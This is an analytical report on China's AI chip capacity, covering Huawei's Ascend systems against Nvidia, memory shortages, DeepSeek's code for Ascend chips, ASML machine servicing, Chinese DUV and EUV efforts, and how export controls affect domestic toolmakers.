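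The Huawei system is the faster of the two, and the electricity it wastes is affordable. Running all year, it uses about 5 million kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each costs about $400,000, a small sum beside the price of 384 processors. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 such systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has 384 processors, together they contain more than 40 percent of the 910Cs sold by then.

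The argument works for a single machine but is harder to extend to a whole country, because every weak chip still needs its own memory. In 2026, Nvidia gets about 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM as Huawei does. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia also has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories supply to Huawei. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia would have nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei if Huawei were limited to Chinese HBM.

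By 2028, Chinese memory makers should have narrowed the gap in HBM to a factor of 11. But Nvidia will by then get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, so the gap in total computing power will still be a factor of about 100. Huawei's processors are too slow to make full use of the extra memory.

Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, which may be a fairer measure for chips used mostly to generate answers. In Epoch AI's model, the total bandwidth of Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. This is the model's strongest evidence that quantity can narrow the gap, though Nvidia would still have about thirty times as much bandwidth in 2028.

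Processors are also harder to connect in larger systems. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 processors can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei achieves this with 384 processors, but not with the 8,192 in its new Atlas 950 system, where data travelling between distant processors has to pass through several shared links that can become congested. An Atlas 950 has 114 times as many processors as Nvidia's Rubin rack and can in theory do about 6.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic. How much of that capacity customers can use will depend on whether their software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring processors.

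Software has been a weakness. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to generate most of its answers to users.

That has begun to change. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek says the code already handles large-scale traffic from real users. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT. With prompts averaging 98,440 tokens (words or fragments of words), the model typically starts to answer in 277 milliseconds and then writes about 138 tokens a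 second for each user.

These are good speeds, but they are partly due to repetition. DeepSeek had already processed and stored 97.2 percent of the average prompt, as happens when a user asks another question about the same document, so the chips had to process only about 2,750 new tokens. One processor handles 26,030 new tokens a second. DeepSeek also gives a figure of 929,600, which includes the stored tokens. Other companies store prompts too, so this is a fair way to run a service, but the larger figure is a poor measure of the chip's speed.

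DeepSeek's release shows that Chinese chips can serve a popular model at a useful speed, but it doesn't include the share of the company's traffic they carry. V4.1 Flash is also built to be quick and cheap to run, and training a larger model would put more strain on the links between processors. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested the 950PR and called Huawei's software and tools "already mature and well developed". They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI, writing a month earlier, judged Huawei's software to be years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's figures support Shan and Patel's view on serving models, but Epoch AI's view is still better supported on training.

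### Horinger and Colossus 2

Satellite images of data centres offer a check on estimates of chip output. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied images of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building and worked out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much electricity the servers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips Huawei had been selling when each building opened.

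By one estimate, Horinger had about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these had as much computing power as about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest AI data centre in the world, had about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

That percentage fell to 5.5 when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, in an update of 27 November, raised its figure for the American site to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. A fourth building at Horinger should open around the end of December and raise the site's total to 104,000. Epoch AI expects the next building, with Ascend 950s, to open in early 2028 and bring the total to 141,000.

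Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. China could have more total computing power than this comparison suggests, since it can spread chips over many smaller sites and owns or rents Nvidia chips. The size of the biggest site matters mainly for training very large models. Horinger is also better evidence of Huawei's past access to foreign parts than of what SMIC can make, because the 910C relied so heavily on TSMC's dies and Korean memory. The building planned for 2028 will be a better test of SMIC's production.

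### What a closing gap would look like

China could double its AI chip output every year and still fall further behind. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace continues, Huawei would have to produce about 2.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 5.5 million in 2028 to keep its present share. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1 million in 2028 if it has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

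Meeting the target for 2027 would take about 2.2 million Ascend 960s. Huawei's figures for its 4,096-chip system imply that each has up to 250 gigabytes of HBM. With 250 gigabytes in each, Huawei would need more than twenty times as much HBM as Epoch AI thinks it will get from Chinese factories in 2026. It could manage with less HBM by giving each chip less memory or by using slower memory, as it does in the 950PR. If Huawei does pass 2.2 million chips, teardowns should show whether it used Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or neither.

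Epoch AI also considered a very optimistic case for China, in which Chinese memory makers process 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which would be a huge increase but only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

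If the process gap narrowed, the evidence would appear sooner, in a phone. If SMIC sold N+4 chips in 2027 with the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, its lag would be seven years instead of eight. To bring the lag back to five years, SMIC would have to match, by about the end of 2027, the density of TSMC's 3 nm process, which entered volume production at the end of 2022. Nothing in SMIC's known plans comes close. For AI chips, the equivalent would be an Ascend that matched Nvidia's B200 well before late 2028, when Huawei expects the 970 to do so. Huawei has already brought the 960 forward by three quarters, so an earlier 970 is possible, but the company would still have to get enough memory to make it in large numbers.

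## Whether China can maintain and replace its foreign machines

China makes all its advanced chips today using immersion machines built by ASML. If the allies stopped selling and servicing these machines, China could probably keep enough of them running to make AI chips at Huawei's present rate for several years. Replacing them will take longer, because Chinese firms have only just begun to build immersion machines, a few at a time, and no Chinese EUV machine has yet made a working chip.

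### The machines already in China

China's immersion machines are hard to count. Low and colleagues put its imports of DUV machines at about 180 between 2021 and 2024. That figure probably covers only immersion machines. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines of all kinds in 2024 alone, and China took more than half of both the immersion and the dry ones, according to sales data that the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained. Machines bought before 2021 and after 2024 could bring the total to the "several hundred" that the American Enterprise Institute gives. A reader's comment under Shilov's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* quotes Shen Bo, ASML's head in China, as saying that the company had about 1,400 machines there, but that count includes dry machines and measuring equipment.

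AEI estimates that China received 90 machines in 2024, which would be about half of the 180. It values the 90 at $5 billion to $7 billion and thinks most are from the NXT:1980 series. The House committee's data show only that China bought a majority of the immersion machines ASML sold that year, which would be at least 65.

Chinese companies were buying ahead of tighter rules. Washington imposed broad controls in October 2022, but AEI notes that the Dutch government did not finish extending its own controls to immersion machines and measuring equipment until September 2024, which left nearly two years for stockpiling. Many buyers were also not yet on any restricted list. SwaySure, PST and SiEn, three chipmakers with links to Huawei, each ranked among ASML's top 30 Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024, but Washington did not restrict them until December 2024.

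China has since bought less. It accounted for 41 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2024, and TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts its share at 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The drop is weak evidence that Chinese machines are replacing foreign ones, because fabs that stockpiled in 2024 need fewer machines now and ASML's sales to customers elsewhere have grown.

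### Running them without ASML

ASML is still allowed to carry out basic maintenance in China, but the rules restrict upgrades that would greatly improve a machine, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese fabs have turned to independent engineers for some of those upgrades. The fabs buy second-hand wafer stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems, some of them from machines that dealers have dismantled abroad. If ASML's engineers left, as the MATCH Act's sponsors want, China would therefore already have some engineers and sources of parts to draw on.

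The forecasts of rapid failure are based on little published engineering evidence. CNAS predicts significant decline within a year, but its figure of one service every six months comes from a single unnamed expert. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) repeats both figures from CNAS, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither CNAS nor AEI gives failure rates for particular parts, and a machine that misses a service does not necessarily stop working.

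Some parts would need servicing or replacement sooner than others. Fabs regularly have to replace the chamber that produces the laser's light, because firing thousands of pulses a second wears it out. The parts that hold the water under the lens also wear, and a bubble or stray particle in the water can spoil the pattern. The stages that carry the wafer and the mask need recalibration. The main lens usually lasts much longer, which helps China because it would be the hardest part to replace.

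A poorly maintained machine would probably lose accuracy before it broke down. ASML's best immersion machines align one exposure with another to within 2.5 nm. If poor calibration doubled the error to 5 nm, a fab could still use the machine for many single-exposure layers, but multi-patterning would produce far more defective chips. China's capacity for AI chips, which rely on multi-patterning, could therefore shrink faster than its capacity for ordinary ones, unless fabs moved their most accurate machines to AI chip production.

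Slow deliveries of spare parts would also reduce production time. ASML meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours because it stores spares near its customers. For example, a machine that needs a new part six times a year would stand idle for 6 days with next-day delivery. If each part took three weeks to find, the machine would stand idle for 126 days, about a third of the year.

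Old machines can last a long time with the right parts and people. CNAS says continued servicing could extend their lives to 30 years. ASML buys back older DUV machines, reconditions them and sells them again, though it does this work in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. Chinese engineers could also strip some machines for parts to repair others.

The closest thing to a real test began in October 2022, when Washington barred Americans without a licence from servicing equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. SMIC later introduced two more 7 nm-class processes. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, used to get about half its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines. This counts against predictions of a collapse within a year. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because the American machines were mainly for etching,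 deposition and inspection, Dutch and Japanese engineers could still visit many fabs, and Washington granted some licences.

The table shows what different rates of loss would do to an assumed fleet of 300 immersion machines, with no replacements.

| Machines lost each year | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 243 | 219 | 177 |
| 30% | 210 | 147 | 103 | 50 |
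| 50% | 150 | 75 | 38 | 9 |
| 90% | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies for 2026 requires only about 7 to 9 machines, even with a yield of 20 percent. If China lost half its fleet every year, it could still meet that target for about five years by giving AI chips priority over all other chips, including phone chips and memory. Matching Nvidia's output would take about 90 machines, and at the same rate of loss China would have fewer than that by the second year. A servicing ban would limit China's ability to expand AI chip production long before it stopped that production, unless nearly all the machines failed as quickly as the most pessimistic experts predict.

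Maintenance would also take up Chinese engineers' time. CNAS argues that China has few experienced lithography engineers and would have to choose between repairing old machines and developing new ones. But some repair work teaches skills needed for development. Engineers who learn why a wafer stage drifts out of alignment are better prepared to design one. Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* reports that ASML wants to keep servicing the machines itself partly to protect sensitive information.

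### Chinese immersion machines

A new lithography machine goes through several stages before it adds much to a country's chip output. Headlines about Chinese machines often describe an early stage as a late one.

| Stage | What has to happen | China's progress with immersion |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | The machine prints a pattern | Yuliangsheng had one by 2025 |
| Factory trial | A fab runs test wafers and reports faults | SMIC was testing it by September 2025 |
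| First production models | The maker builds and delivers several machines of one design | A state-owned company planned about five for 2026 |
| Volume chip production | Fabs make chips on the machines every day at a good yield | SMIC was aiming to start from 2027 |

Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the toolmaker SiCarrier, was founded only in 2022. The *Financial Times* compared its lithography machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, released in about 2008. The machine's "28 nm" label refers to a process node, not the width of the lines it prints. SMIC has used the machine with multi-patterning to make 7 nm-class chips, according to TrendForce's account of the *Financial Times* story, and could in theory reach 5 nm with much lower yields. By late 2025, Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines for testing.

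On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines and planned to build about five that year and 20 in 2027. The next day Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Aishengna has 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital and two state-owned shareholders. Engineers have joined it from Yuliangsheng, which shares its address, and from SMEE, an older Shanghai lithography company.

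Two news organisations with their own sources therefore support the claim that production has begun, and the corporate records are consistent with it. The planned numbers come only from The Information. It expected SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT to receive machines later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Either way, fabs still had to test the machines. Reuters used the term "mass-producing", but five machines a year is closer to a pilot run.

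Five machines would be just under 4 percent of ASML's yearly output of about 130. If Aishengna builds 20 in 2027 and ASML expands as planned to about 169, the share would rise to about 12 percent. Aishengna has published no figures for speed or accuracy, while ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour. JP Morgan analysts warned after the news that volume manufacturing depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs".

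Still, 20 machines would be useful to China. If each did half the work of an ASML machine, they would do the work of 10, slightly more than Huawei needs for its 2026 target. But they would have to be accurate enough for multi-patterning, which is the hardest thing for a new machine to achieve. Using them for the easier layers and ordinary chips would be safer, and would free ASML machines for AI chips.

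Parts are a more immediate limit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that many critical components still come from Japan, and that delays there have held production in 2026 to about five machines. Japan could therefore slow Aishengna by restricting those parts. Chemicals are another weak point. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use. Photoresist spoils, so a fab cannot stockpile it for years as it can a machine.

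SiCarrier's network is trying to fill some of these gaps. It includes one company that makes precision optics and another that has produced chip chemicals, including photoresist, since 2022. Good lenses may take the longest to develop. ASML depends entirely on the German company Carl Zeiss SMT for its optics, and has told investors that it would "effectively cease" to be able to do business if Zeiss stopped supplying it.

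### SMEE's other machines

SMEE, founded in 2002, was China's main hope in lithography for two decades. The term "DUV" causes confusion about its machines because it covers light of two wavelengths and both dry and immersion models.

| Type of machine | Light | SMEE's record |
|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm, longer than DUV | Regular sales, mostly for packaging |
| KrF | 248 nm DUV | About $50 million of sales in the early 2010s, then discontinued |
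| Dry ArF | 193 nm DUV | The SSA600, a 90 nm-class machine with negligible sales |
| Immersion ArF | 193 nm DUV with water | The SSA800, a 28 nm-class machine that no fab is known to have adopted |

In December 2023 an SMEE shareholder announced online that the company had built a 28 nm machine, then deleted the post. Two years later, a government contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number started new rumours, but the contract was for a KrF machine with an alignment error of up to 15 nm, far too large for fine multi-patterning. SMEE has since moved its packaging business into another company, AMIES, and now works on more advanced machines. The move of SMEE's engineers to Aishengna matters more than SMEE's sales of older equipment, which are a poor guide to China's progress with immersion lithography.

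### The parts of an EUV machine

EUV is a much bigger step, because nearly every part has to change and each depends on the others. The light source must be bright and steady. Air absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum. The light reflects off mirrors and a mask before it reaches the wafer. The stages must move the mask and wafer together at high speed, and the photoresist must react to the little light that arrives.

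Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent is left after ten reflections. If each mirror reflected 65 percent instead, only 1.3 percent would remain, and the fab would need a light source twice as powerful to work at the same speed. A resist that needs less light could make up for some of the loss, but such resists tend to print rougher lines.

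A team can demonstrate each part of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in a laboratory and still be far from a usable machine. War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, describes tolerances often smaller than an atom across thousands of interdependent processes. A little vibration, heat or contamination in one place can spoil the result everywhere else. Nikon and Canon, both experienced lithography companies, tried to develop EUV and gave up.

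### China's EUV prototype and light sources

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but had not yet made working chips. Beijing wants it to make them by 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. After that, it could still take years for the machine to become fast and reliable enough for a fab to use every day.

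The team used parts from old ASML machines and others from ASML, Nikon and Canon suppliers, which it bought on second-hand markets through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and work out how to rebuild them. Insiders said the project would have been "nearly impossible" without the former ASML employees who work on it. Low and colleagues compare the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. That comparison may overstate the prototype's progress, because ASML's machines could print wafers, while Tom's Hardware reports that the Shenzhen machine had not exposed one.

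Other Chinese groups work on light sources alone. One, led by former ASML scientist Lin Nan, has a source that converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, compared with about 5.5 percent for a commercial source, so it would need about 60 percent more laser power to produce the same amount of light. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light with a different method. ASML's sources deliver about 600 watts, so each exposure would take about six times as long with the Harbin source.

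In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented another EUV light source. The company says that 90 percent of the source's components are Chinese and that it will be ready for commercial use between 2029 and 2031. The light source is only one part of an EUV machine, and Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that it performs far below what chipmakers need. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He points out that a South Korean company, Esol, has also built an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, which means little for commercial chip production.

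### How long ASML took

ASML spent €6 billion and 17 years on EUV research, but the wider effort took longer. An American-led consortium began commercial development in 1997, and ASML joined in 1999. It shipped demonstration machines from 2006, a full prototype in 2010 and a model for volume production in 2017. Samsung and TSMC first used EUV commercially in 2019, and TSMC's 5 nm process followed in 2020.

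Low and colleagues apply dates like these to China in two ways. They measure how long the whole industry took to develop each technology and add that to the year China began. They also match China's latest prototype to an old ASML machine and add the time ASML needed after that machine.

| Goal | Starting point abroad | Years to goal | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm chips with immersion | First research DUV machine, 1988 | 30 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
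| | ASML's first KrF machine, 1991 | 27 | SMEE's first KrF machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| | ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| 5 nm chips with EUV | EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | Made in China 2025 plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| | EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | Larger Chinese effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| | ASML's demonstration machines, 2006 to 2008 | 12 to 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

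The forecasts that start from prototypes are more convincing, because SMEE's founding date is a poor guide to what Yuliangsheng's engineers can do now, and nobody can say exactly when China's EUV effort began. But all the forecasts assume that China will move at the same speed as ASML and its partners.

UBS, a Swiss bank, is more optimistic about Chinese immersion machines. It expects high-volume production between 2028 and 2031, but no Chinese EUV machine within a decade. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, UBS analysts studied patents for lasers and light sources and placed China roughly where ASML was in 2004. Patents are a rough guide because they do not show whether a machine works, and the ones UBS studied cover only some of its parts.

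The two immersion forecasts are partly about different things. UBS forecasts when China will build the machines in large numbers, while Low and colleagues forecast when fabs will use them to make 7 nm chips at scale. China could be building dozens of machines for 28 nm chips by 2030 and still need several more years to make them accurate enough for 7 nm. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004, and TSMC did not make 7 nm chips commercially until 2018.

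Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, predicts that China will have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction could be right without differing much from the slower forecasts, because ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

### Why China might be faster or slower

China knows which methods work. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before it settled on tin, so Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can also study decades of published research and take apart the hundreds of DUV machines in the country. Former ASML employees bring unpublished practical knowledge. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML's systems several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the theft was unlikely to do it serious harm.

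Money is unlikely to hold the project back. The third round of China's main chip investment fund has about $48 billion, with lithography among its targets, and the government does not need to make a profit on its first machines. Demand is also stronger than it was for ASML, whose early EUV customers bought only tens of machines a year, mostly to make phone chips. Low and colleagues think China could want more than 100 a year. AI may help with simulations and with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, but engineers will still have to build the mirrors, run the wafers and find out what went wrong.

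China's suppliers are the strongest reason to expect slower progress. ASML could get optics from Zeiss and lasers from the German company Trumpf, both of which already led the world in their fields. Many of the Chinese suppliers grew out of university laboratories and have little experience making the same part thousands of times. Work on EUV resists has barely started in China. One missing part can delay the whole machine, and more money does not always help a supplier learn to make it sooner. The House committee suggests that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use.

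ASML also had better partners. TSMC, Samsung and Intel invested in the company, and TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that one of its directors called them "one team". SMIC has less experience at the leading edge, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine, the etching machine or the resist was at fault when a wafer fails. Export controls on the best inspection equipment make the diagnosis harder still.

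These differences should help China more with immersion than with EUV. Its engineers can open a working immersion machine, copy a part and test the copy in the same machine. They have no complete EUV machine to copy, and DUV machines contain none of the special mirrors or light sources that EUV uses. China might well beat the mid-2030s forecast for immersion by a few years, but there is less reason to expect the same for EUV. Official targets are a poor guide to when either will arrive. In 2015 a government advisory committee aimed for domestic immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030.

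### Etching, deposition and inspection

China has done better with other equipment. Chinese machines accounted for 35 percent of what its fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to the country's chip industry association. The share was above 40 percent in etching and deposition, 25 percent in measurement and inspection, and 18 percent in lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for older chips or packaging.

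Strength in etching and deposition is especially useful without EUV, because multi-patterning depends on them. Weakness in inspection is serious because engineers need precise measurements to improve a new lithography machine. In March 2026, SMIC's co-founder and the heads of YMTC, Naura and a design software company called China's equipment industry "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Routes around EUV

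China could also try nanoimprint lithography instead of ASML's method. It presses a mould into a soft film on the wafer, and needs neither EUV light nor EUV mirrors. Canon sells such a machine. But the mould touches the wafer, so a particle caught between them can damage both, and the fab has to replace the mould when it wears. Nanoimprint suits memory chips better than processors, because memory has repeating patterns and spare cells that can replace faulty ones.

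Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on a different way to produce EUV light, called steady-state microbunching, which would send tightly packed groups of electrons around a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference. The project has reportedly received money for a test site. If it succeeded, China could avoid the difficulty of hitting tin droplets with a laser, but it would still need the mirrors, masks, stages and resist. An American company, xLight, is developing another accelerator-based source for ASML's machines.

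X-rays have an even shorter wavelength than EUV. Researchers explored X-ray lithography in the 1990s, and the American start-up Substrate is trying it again. The technology is at an early stage, like the accelerators, and there is no sign that it will give China advanced chips sooner than copying ASML's method would.

### Milestones to watch

The best evidence that a Chinese immersion machine works would be a repeat order. A fab may accept its first one because the government asked it to, but if SMIC, Hua Hong or CXMT runs one for a year and then buys ten more, the machine probably works. Delivery of most of the 20 machines planned for 2027 would also be significant, particularly if they no longer contained Japanese parts. Even then, if fabs used the machines only for easy layers, that would show that China still needed ASML. Using them to print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip would show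 that China could replace ASML where it matters most.

Industry leaders have proposed that China steadily produce 14 nm chips on Chinese equipment and run a trial 7 nm line with no foreign machines, apparently by the end of the current five-year plan in 2030. Whether China meets this target would help to test the forecasts. If it did, volume production at 7 nm could follow in the early 2030s, somewhat ahead of ASML's pace.

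China's next steps in EUV are to expose a wafer and then make a working chip. Building a complete machine that a fab could test would be more important than either. ASML took two to four years to go from demonstration machines to a full prototype. At ASML's pace, China would have a full prototype between 2027 and 2029 and a model for volume production between 2034 and 2036. If the Shenzhen machine makes a working chip in 2028, Beijing will have met its target, but ASML's record suggests that China will still be about ten years from making 5 nm chips in volume.

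## Whether export controls speed up domestic substitutes

Chinese makers received 10 percent of what fabs in China spent on wafer-processing machines in 2021 and 21 percent in 2025. Between those years, the United States and its allies introduced their broadest controls on such machines. The controls may have caused the growth, as ASML's warnings about immersion machines suggest, but China had been trying to replace foreign machines for years, and the controls also made some Chinese machines harder to build.

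### More customers, less foreign help

Controls send customers to Chinese toolmakers. A fab that can no longer buy an American etching machine, or fears that it soon won't be able to, orders a Chinese one. The maker gains money for its next model and the factory experience that ASML's Chinese rivals have lacked, and its machines become less risky for other fabs to order. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production, according to CSIS. CSIS thinks the controls aligned what Chinese fabs wanted to buy with what Chinese toolmakers planned to build.

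Controls also take away foreign help. Until October 2022, American companies could generally sell Chinese toolmakers important components and expert advice. A toolmaker that loses these has to find or invent replacements before it can improve its own product. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how foreign toolmakers trained the engineers of Chinese fabs, and how some did contract research on advanced processes for them. Chinese toolmakers also need working fabs to learn in, because an etching machine has no wafers to process if the fab's lithography machines stop.

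Whether export controls speed up or slow down domestic substitutes depends on what they cover. A ban on finished chipmaking machines mostly speeds them up by creating customers for Chinese makers, while a ban on components and advice mostly slows them down by taking away foreign help. CSIS suggests that American and Dutch controls between 2018 and 2020 made China keener to build its own machines but didn't make foreign help much harder to get. The rules of 2022 and 2023 did restrict that help, and by then China's desire to build its own machines was already close to its limit.

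### What China was doing anyway

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how many Chinese machines the fabs would have bought without them. They would certainly have bought some. China called for self-sufficiency in chip technology in a 2006 plan, and in 2015 it set targets for particular machines. Half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes was supposed to be Chinese by 2020, and 30 percent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm processes was supposed to be Chinese by 2025. The equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion of state support in 2021 alone, a year before the broad American controls.

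Research spending doesn't show a sudden change in 2022 either. CSIS added up research spending at China's eight largest listed toolmakers and found that it grew very fast from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. The data leave out Huawei's toolmaking affiliates, which may be spending a great deal.

Companies also react to controls they expect, so the years before a control takes effect are not a clean baseline. In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips. The next year the flash memory maker YMTC began removing American products from its supply chain, although no significant American controls applied to it at the time. More than 800 people from YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time. If fear of future controls counts as an effect of controls, the effect started earlier and is larger than a comparison of 2021 with 2025 would suggest.

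### What the fabs bought

Estimates of the Chinese share vary partly because some count machines and others count money spent. The 35 percent often quoted for 2025 is a share of the machines installed, up from about 25 percent a year earlier (Wang 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). By the value of purchases, the share was only about 23 percent (이 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*). If both figures describe the same machines, the average Chinese machine costs a little over half as much as the average foreign one. China makes few of the most expensive kinds, which would explain some of the difference.

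The research firm MIR has figures by value for several types of machine, which 凤凰网 relays from the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei*.

| Chinese share of purchases in China, by value (%) | 2021 | 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafer-processing machines | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| Etching | 10 | 37 | 27 |
| Cleaning | 23 | 30 | 7 |
| Packaging and testing | 19 | 36 | 17 |

CSIS put the overall share at 9.6 percent in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein estimated 15 percent. If the CSIS figure is comparable with MIR's, the share hardly moved in the first year after the October 2022 controls and then doubled over the next two years.

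Such a delay makes sense, because Chinese fabs first responded by buying more foreign machines while they could. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* reports that the average price of the lithography machines China imported rose by more than 200 percent over roughly two years from early 2022. Chinese buyers had moved to much more advanced models, as ASML's average price for machines other than EUV rose by only about 20 percent.

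Chinese toolmakers later began to take sales from foreign rivals. In the year to March 2026, five big Japanese toolmakers' sales in China fell by 12 percent, their first annual decline. Sales fell by 20 percent for the three that make wafer-processing machines. China's total spending on equipment was almost unchanged in 2025, at about $49 billion, so a shrinking market does not explain the decline.

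Sales by Chinese toolmakers have grown quickly throughout. Rhodium Group reported in December 2024 that the combined sales of the five largest listed makers of wafer-processing machines had grown at an annual rate of at least 30 percent for nine quarters in a row. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that sales at nine of ten listed toolmakers grew by 13.9 to 49.1 percent in the first half of 2026. Their gross margins mostly did not rise with their sales. Toolmakers can normally charge more when customers have no other suppliers, so this suggests that Chinese toolmakers still compete hard on price, either with foreign companies or with one another.

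The most recent growth has other causes too. In *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, Li (2026) attributes record orders to investment in AI chips, memory and packaging, and warns that late component deliveries could delay the machines. A worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment is also sending Chinese buyers to domestic suppliers. Both the investment and the switch to domestic suppliers would have happened to some extent without export controls.

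### Was substitution faster where controls were tighter?

Packaging and testing machines are a rough comparison group, because the controls have mostly not applied to them. The Chinese share of purchases rose by 17 percentage points for these machines, to 1.9 times its earlier level, and by 11 points for wafer-processing machines, to 2.1 times its earlier level. If packaging and testing machines show what would have happened without controls, the controls had little overall effect on the Chinese share, or even a negative one.

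Etching's share, by contrast, rose by 10 points more than that of packaging and testing, as one would expect if controls pushed fabs towards Chinese machines, but cleaning's share rose by 10 points less. The comparison is crude, since packaging machines are simpler and their buyers may also fear future controls, but it suggests that controls cannot explain most of the growth.

Tavenner (2026), in *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On*, finds that Chinese companies lost world market share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools in 2025. This does not necessarily contradict the packaging figures, because a company can supply a larger share of the machines bought in China while losing ground elsewhere. In wafer processing, she finds the largest gains in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning, with lithography among the weakest areas.

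China has replaced the fewest foreign machines in lithography and inspection, which are under some of the tightest controls. The allies chose to control those machines because China found them hardest to make, as Khan recommended when looking for chokepoints. The difficulty of the technology could therefore explain both the controls and the slow progress, so the pattern doesn't show that tight controls slow substitution.

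CSIS, drawing on Bernstein's work, also thinks a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than export controls do. It cites solar cells, where the United States never restricted exports of the machines that make silicon cells, yet China now dominates production of both the cells and the machines. Naura makes equipment for solar cells as well as chips. Foreign companies can train a rival by selling to it, so continued sales do not guarantee a lasting lead.

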